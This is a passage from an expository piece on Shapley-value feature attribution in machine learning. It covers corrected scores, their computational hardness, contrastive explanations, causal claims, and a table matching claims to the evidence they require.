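Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 and treat feature 2 as irrelevant. But under their definition, a difference of exactly 0.5 counts as no change, so x2 = 1 also guarantees the prediction and feature 2 is relevant. Their example works with any smaller tolerance.

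The corrected scores carry less information about the size of a feature's effect. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires scores to stay the same when someone relabels the model's outputs, as long as the explained output remains distinct from the others. Such scores can't show whether a feature changed a predicted price by £1,000 or £100,000. They also give a feature no credit for making a prediction almost certain.

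Computation is another obstacle. For some families of logical circuits, efficient algorithms exist for the standard scores, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. They also propose a payoff that is easier to compute, the probability that the prediction stays the same given the known values. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and scores based on this payoff never did. They aren't guaranteed to avoid the problem, though. For a yes-or-no classifier, they differ from the standard scores only by a reversed sign when the output is 0, so feature 4 in the four-feature example still scores zero.

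Someone who wants a different decision needs a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed. In XOR, changing either bit is enough. In the four-feature example, changing feature 2 is enough, and so is changing features 1 and 4 together. A reader would not learn about the second option from feature 4's standard score of zero. SHAP scores are still useful for explaining why a prediction is above or below average, as long as the explanation specifies the average.

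### Which claims a score supports

Causal claims need the most care, because even an experiment can miss an XOR effect. If an experimenter randomises X1 but not X2, Y equals 1 half the time in both arms, so the average effect is zero. Randomising both bits and comparing all four combinations reveals the effect. Causal Shapley values use the expected output after an intervention, which requires a causal model. Raskutti and colleagues point out that positive and negative gains can cancel in these values too.

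In the table, "population score" means a score under a monotone payoff such as explained variance, computed from the true distribution.

| Claim | Required evidence | Does a Shapley score suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is associated with the target on its own | An independence test or a first-in gain | No |
| The feature adds to the payoff of at least one coalition | A positive population score | Yes, but a fitted score also needs checks on new data |
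| The feature adds nothing to the payoff of any coalition | A population score of exactly zero | Yes for that payoff, but a fitted score near zero is not enough |
| The model needs the feature | A refitted model without it | No |
| Several features can go at once | A refitted model without the whole group | Only if their population scores are all exactly zero |
| Two features interact | A comparison with the best additive model | No |
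| A measurement is a disease marker | An association, alone or in a named combination, that holds in new data, and an explanation of how it arises | No |
| A model treats all subgroups equally | Decision rates and sample sizes for every subgroup | No, though a total population score of zero shows equal approval rates |
| These values guarantee this decision | A logical proof or an exhaustive check | No |
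| A different value would have changed this decision | The model's output with that value changed | No |
| Changing the feature would change the outcome | A randomised experiment that also varies possible partners, or a justified causal model | No |
| The feature deserves this share of the credit | An agreed payoff and agreement on the Shapley axioms | Yes |
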